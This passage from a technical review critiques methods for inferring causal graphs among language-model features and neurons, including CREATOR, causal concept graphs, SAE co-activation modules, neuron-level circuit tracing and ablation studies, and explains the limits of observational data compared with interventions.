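Chen, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement*, use several environments to identify the features. For environment k, their model is

```
y⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾ᵀ y⁽ᵏ⁾ + Ω⁽ᵏ⁾ z⁽ᵏ⁾      hidden variables and their noise
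x⁽ᵏ⁾ = H y⁽ᵏ⁾                      activations
```

The graph and H are the same in every environment, but the arrow strengths (W) and the noise can differ. The CREATOR algorithm looks for a combination of activations that, in every environment, is independent of the residuals left after regressing the activations on it. With non-Gaussian noise, only a variable without causes passes this test. CREATOR removes that variable's influence, searches for the next one, and finally deletes arrows that the differences between environments don't support.

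As a test, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 and DeepSeek write news, fairy tales and plain texts, each with a background, a condition and an ending. They fed these to six other language models, took the last-layer activations and looked for three hidden variables. Based on common sense, they expected three arrows in each model: background → condition, condition → ending and background → ending. CREATOR found 15 of the 18 arrows across the six models, while an older method, LiNGCReL, found 8.

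The expected graph joins every pair of variables, so this test can't penalise a method for adding arrows where none belong. A method that joined every pair and put the variables in a random order would get 9 of the 18 right on average. By that standard, CREATOR did well, but LiNGCReL did no better than guessing.

Even with unlimited data, CREATOR's guarantee is weak for this graph. The method can leave a variable mixed with one of its causes if that cause also affects everything the variable affects. Here the background affects both the condition and the ending, and the condition affects only the ending, so the "condition" variable may contain some background. The "ending" variable may contain some of both.

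The expected arrows also describe how the parts of a story connect. The six models didn't write these stories, and common sense about plots can't show how a model processes them. Chen and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

### Causal Concept Graphs

Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, report what looks like stronger evidence, because they score their graphs by setting features to zero. They ran GPT-2 Medium on 300 questions from each of three reasoning benchmarks and averaged the layer-12 activations over all the tokens in each question. For each benchmark, they trained an SAE with 256 features, of which exactly 13 were active per question, and kept the 64 most frequently active. They then fitted the linear model C ≈ CW, where C is the table of feature values and W contains the weights of the arrows. They fitted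 it as NOTEARS does, except that they penalized cycles instead of strictly forbidding them. They attribute the penalty to DAGMA, but the printed formula is the NOTEARS function.

The resulting graphs have 226 to 260 arrows. Averaging over tokens removes the order of the tokens, so the graphs can't show one step of reasoning following another in the text.

To test a graph, Meherab and colleagues took the 20 features with the most outgoing arrows and paired them with 20 random ones. They set each feature to zero and measured Δ, the average change in the features that its arrows point to. The Causal Fidelity Score is the average over pairs of

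min(Δ(chosen) / max(Δ(random), 0.001), 10)

They also tried other ways of choosing the features:

| Features chosen by | Average score |
|---|---|
| Number of outgoing arrows | 5.65 |
| Variance | 3.38 |
| Size of activation | 2.48 |
| Chance | 1.03 |

For the effects in the first row, Meherab and colleagues set features to zero in the fitted linear model, not in GPT-2. That model predicts feature j by adding up cₖwₖⱼ over all the features k, so setting cᵢ to zero removes only the term cᵢwᵢⱼ. The measured "effect" of a feature is therefore its own activation multiplied by the average weight of its outgoing arrows. An arrow could raise this score even if it were completely wrong about GPT-2, so the first row doesn't establish that the graph finds the features with the most causal influence there.

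The score also depends heavily on features with no outgoing arrows. A random feature of this kind has no effect in the fitted model, so the ratio reaches the cap of 10 for almost any chosen feature. If 52% of the random features had no outgoing arrows and the rest had the same effect as the chosen ones, the score would be 0.52 × 10 + 0.48 × 1 = 5.68, about what Meherab and colleagues report. They acknowledge that many ratios reach the cap and therefore call the score a lower bound. They also make a better suggestion, which is to compare only with random features that have outgoing arrows.

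The figure for chance is also puzzling. In the example above, comparing random features with one another would give about 2.7, because a feature with arrows would often be paired with one without. The published figure is 1.032 on all three benchmarks.

Two further problems concern the data. First, Meherab and colleagues learned and scored each graph on the same questions. Second, the prompts for LogiQA, the benchmark with the highest score, have a word count near zero because the dataset keeps its text in separate fields. If GPT-2 received only those prompts, the LogiQA graph can't reflect any reasoning about the questions.

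### Arrows between features in the same layer

Setting the features to zero in GPT-2 itself would have raised a more basic problem, because an SAE computes all its features at once from the same activations, and no feature enters the calculation of another. If we overwrite the "Dallas" feature at layer 12, the network doesn't recompute the "Texas" feature at layer 12, and only later layers can respond. (Rebuilding the activations and encoding them again might change the "Texas" feature, but only because the two features' directions overlap.) An arrow between two features at the same layer and token therefore can't represent a step in that run of the network.

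The same is true of an arrow from an earlier token to a later one within a layer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design, in which each layer adds its output to a running total for every token. A layer combines information from different tokens by reading the totals from the previous layer. The layer-12 total at one token can therefore depend on the layer-11 totals at earlier tokens, but not on their layer-12 totals.

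A discovery algorithm that assumes no hidden common causes will still draw such arrows, because features in one layer are often correlated through something earlier layers computed. The two activations that both rose with the umbrella input are an example.

An arrow within a layer could still mean something else, and each meaning needs a different test:

| What an arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas" might describe | How to test it |
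|---|---|
| The text: writers who mention Dallas often mention Texas | Study or change how people write |
| An earlier step: a "Dallas" feature in a lower layer helped to produce "Texas" | Change the lower layer and rerun the network |
| Generated text: the "Dallas" feature makes the model write a word, which it then reads | Change the feature while the model is writing |
| The autoencoder: with exactly 13 features active, one can push out another | Train the SAE with a different limit |

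The first meaning best fits the arrow from "appeals" to "affirmed". Pythia was processing text that people had already written, so its features could not have affected the next word. The arrow probably reflects how courts write judgments. The second meaning would be the most useful for interpretability, but data from one layer can't distinguish it from a common cause in the layers below.

### Changing activations and rerunning the network

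Experiments avoid this problem by changing something in one layer and measuring the response in a later one. There are several ways to make the change:

- Ablation sets an activation or feature to zero, or to its average over a dataset.
- Activation patching replaces it with its value from a run on a different input.
- An interchange intervention is a patch whose result a proposed causal model predicts in advance.

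Suppose researchers think that a language model finds "the capital of the state containing Dallas" by first identifying the state and then its capital. They run the model on the same question about Oakland, copy the activations that supposedly represent the state, and insert them into the run about Dallas. Their hypothesis predicts that the answer will change from Austin to Sacramento. If such predictions hold for every variable in the hypothesis and every pair of inputs, the small causal graph city → state → capital is a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks in 2021. In practice, researchers test a sample of pairs and report how often the predictions hold.

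Recorded activations can't replace these experiments. Suppose an activation h₂ is zero on every prompt in a dataset. The functions F = h₁ and F = h₁ + 5h₂ then fit the data equally well, but raising h₂ by 1 changes the output by 0 under the first and by 5 under the second. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves a general version of this. If an edit moves the activations, on average, in a direction that the recorded prompts don't cover, no score computed from those records can determine even the sign of the edit's effect without further assumptions about the network. In the paper's data, nearly all of a typical steering edit lay in uncovered directions, though this is unsurprising with at most 11 prompts per group.

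Someone with access to the network can instead compute its gradient, which shows how the output responds to a small change in each activation. Across four combinations of language model and SAE, Guo and colleagues used gradients to predict whether zeroing a feature would raise or lower the output. When zeroing had any effect, the gradient predictions were right in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for predictions from a linear fit to recorded activations.

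Guo and colleagues give the example of Gemma-2-9B's response to "In Turkey, people commonly speak". An observational method ranked one feature first, but zeroing it barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Zeroing the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability from 35% to 40%. They picked this example after seeing the results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

### Modules and circuits

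A correlation graph can still be useful if an experiment follows. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) connects features in different layers by similarity, describes the result as primarily correlational, and names ablation as the way to establish causation.

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) grouped features by correlation and then intervened on the model. They ran Gemma 2 2B on short prompts, such as questions about capital cities, and connected two features in adjacent layers if their activations had a correlation above 0.9 across the tokens of a prompt. Removing features that are active in more than 1% of ordinary text left separate connected groups, or modules, including one for China and another for languages.

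Deng and colleagues then set one module to zero and amplified another. When they replaced the China module with the Nigeria module in a question about China's language, Gemma answered "English". The table shows how often it gave the answer they were aiming for:

| Modules replaced | Country facts | Word translation | Verb forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept (such as China) | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation (such as capital city) | 93% | 98% | 23% |
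| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

These are real effects on the model's output, and the first two columns are impressive. But the experiments test whole modules, and steering with a module could work perfectly even if every arrow inside it were wrong. If two features are each active on the word "China" and on no other token in the prompt, their correlation is exactly 1, whether or not the earlier feature affects the later one.

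Arora and colleagues test smaller units. They trace circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour, among individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. This avoids having to learn a dictionary of features. To evaluate a circuit, they replace the activations of all the other neurons with their averages. If m measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer, then

faithfulness = [m(circuit only) − m(nothing)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing)]

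where "nothing" means that every neuron is ablated. Completeness is the same ratio with m(everything except the circuit) in place of m(circuit only). A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. For example, if m is 4 for the full model, 0 for nothing, 3.6 for the circuit alone and 0.4 for everything else, the two scores are 0.9 and 0.1.

About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures in the task of choosing "is" or "are" to match a subject. Arora and colleagues also removed the weakest arrows from a graph of the 1,000 most important neurons, and they had to keep roughly 100,000 arrows for faithfulness to exceed 0.8. So the behaviour depends on few neurons, but the graph connecting them is far too large for a person to read.

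For the question about Dallas, the researchers found 257 neurons and selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which they sorted into six groups such as "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, as expected if the model reasons in the proposed way. In most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. This is good evidence that these neurons matter, although the researchers chose the groups and the factors by hand.

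### Testing arrows between features

*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tests feature-to-feature arrows more directly, in models trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. In Geneformer, Kendiukhov set 120 SAE features to zero one at a time, reran the model on 200 cells and recorded every feature in later layers that changed substantially and consistently. The paper reports 52,116 such arrows in total, but its per-layer figures add up to 164,872.

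An arrow here is evidence about the model's computation, because someone changed the first feature and observed the second, but it doesn't show that the effect is direct. For example, one chain runs from a DNA damage feature in layer 0 to another in layer 5 and then to a cell division feature in layer 17. Zeroing the first feature also changes the last. Kendiukhov interprets this as a connection that bypasses layer 5, but the effect may have travelled through layer 5. Testing this would require zeroing the first feature while holding the layer-5 features at their original values.

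Kendiukhov also calls 80% of the arrows inhibitory because zeroing the first feature lowered the second. But a drop like this normally means that the first feature raises the second, which is the opposite of inhibition.

Kendiukhov cites the overlap between ablation results and a co-activation graph as further support, but this overlap is no reason to trust arrows drawn from co-activation alone. Of the features affected by ablation, 91% to 95% also appear as targets in the co-activation graph. That graph included between 89% and 95% of all the features in the same layers, so features picked at random would overlap about as much.

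The arrows also don't describe biology very well. When Kendiukhov compared the model with experiments that suppress real genes, the model predicted the direction of change correctly in 56.4% of cases, only slightly better than chance. An arrow that has been tested and found correct inside a model therefore may not hold in the cells whose data the model was trained on.

### Backup pathways and unnatural activations

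A feature may have contributed to the output even if ablating it changes nothing. Suppose the output is 1 when either of two features is active, and both are. Zeroing one leaves the output at 1 because the other is a backup, like Billy's rock in the bottle example. Zeroing both shows that they matter, but testing every pair among thousands of features would take millions of runs.

Completeness helps detect backups outside a circuit. If two separate groups of neurons can each produce the right answer, a circuit containing only one of them has a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1 instead of 0. The good scores on both measures for "is" and "are" therefore suggest that little outside the circuit could have produced the right answer in its place, at least for the simple sentences in that test.

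Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, looked for redundancy among SAE features tied to a single word, which are some of the simplest. In 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer, zeroing these features lowered the model's score for the word significantly more than zeroing comparable features did. Zeroing them in early layers mainly disrupted later layers, while zeroing them in late layers mainly affected the output directly.

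They also ranked words using the activations at the same layer, before and after each ablation, and counted a word as recovered if its rank stayed within roughly twice its original value. With SAEs from the LlamaScope collection, this happened for 96% to 98% of features, and they conclude that other features can take over. With GemmaScope SAEs on the two Gemma 2 models, the figure was 62% to 71%. However, the language models may account for the difference, because the tests across all layers used LlamaScope only on Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1, and the other SAEs only on Gemma models.

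A cleaner comparison uses one model, Gemma-3-1B, where 91% of words recovered with GemmaScope but only 68% with another type of SAE. The apparent importance of a feature therefore depends on which SAE produced it. But high recovery doesn't always indicate a backup, because a word also keeps its rank if the feature contributed little to it. A ranking taken at the same layer also can't show whether later layers compensate.

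Ablation can also produce effects that never occur in normal use. Suppose a later neuron computes max(0, A − B), where A and B are always equal on real text. The neuron is never active on real text, but if we set B to zero while A is 1, it becomes active and may change the output. The arrow from B to the neuron correctly describes the network's computation, but this dependence has no effect on what the model does with real text.

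Replacing a feature's activation with its average can produce a value the feature never takes, such as 1 for a feature that is 0 on half of all prompts and 2 on the other half. Patching uses a value from a real run, but that value may not fit with the activations around it. In 2018, Harradon and colleagues intervened on autoencoder features partly to avoid this problem, expecting the rebuilt activations to keep their usual relationships. A graph of features within one layer, even though its arrows aren't steps in the computation, could show which features usually change along with the one a researcher wants to edit, so the researcher can change them together before rerunning the network.
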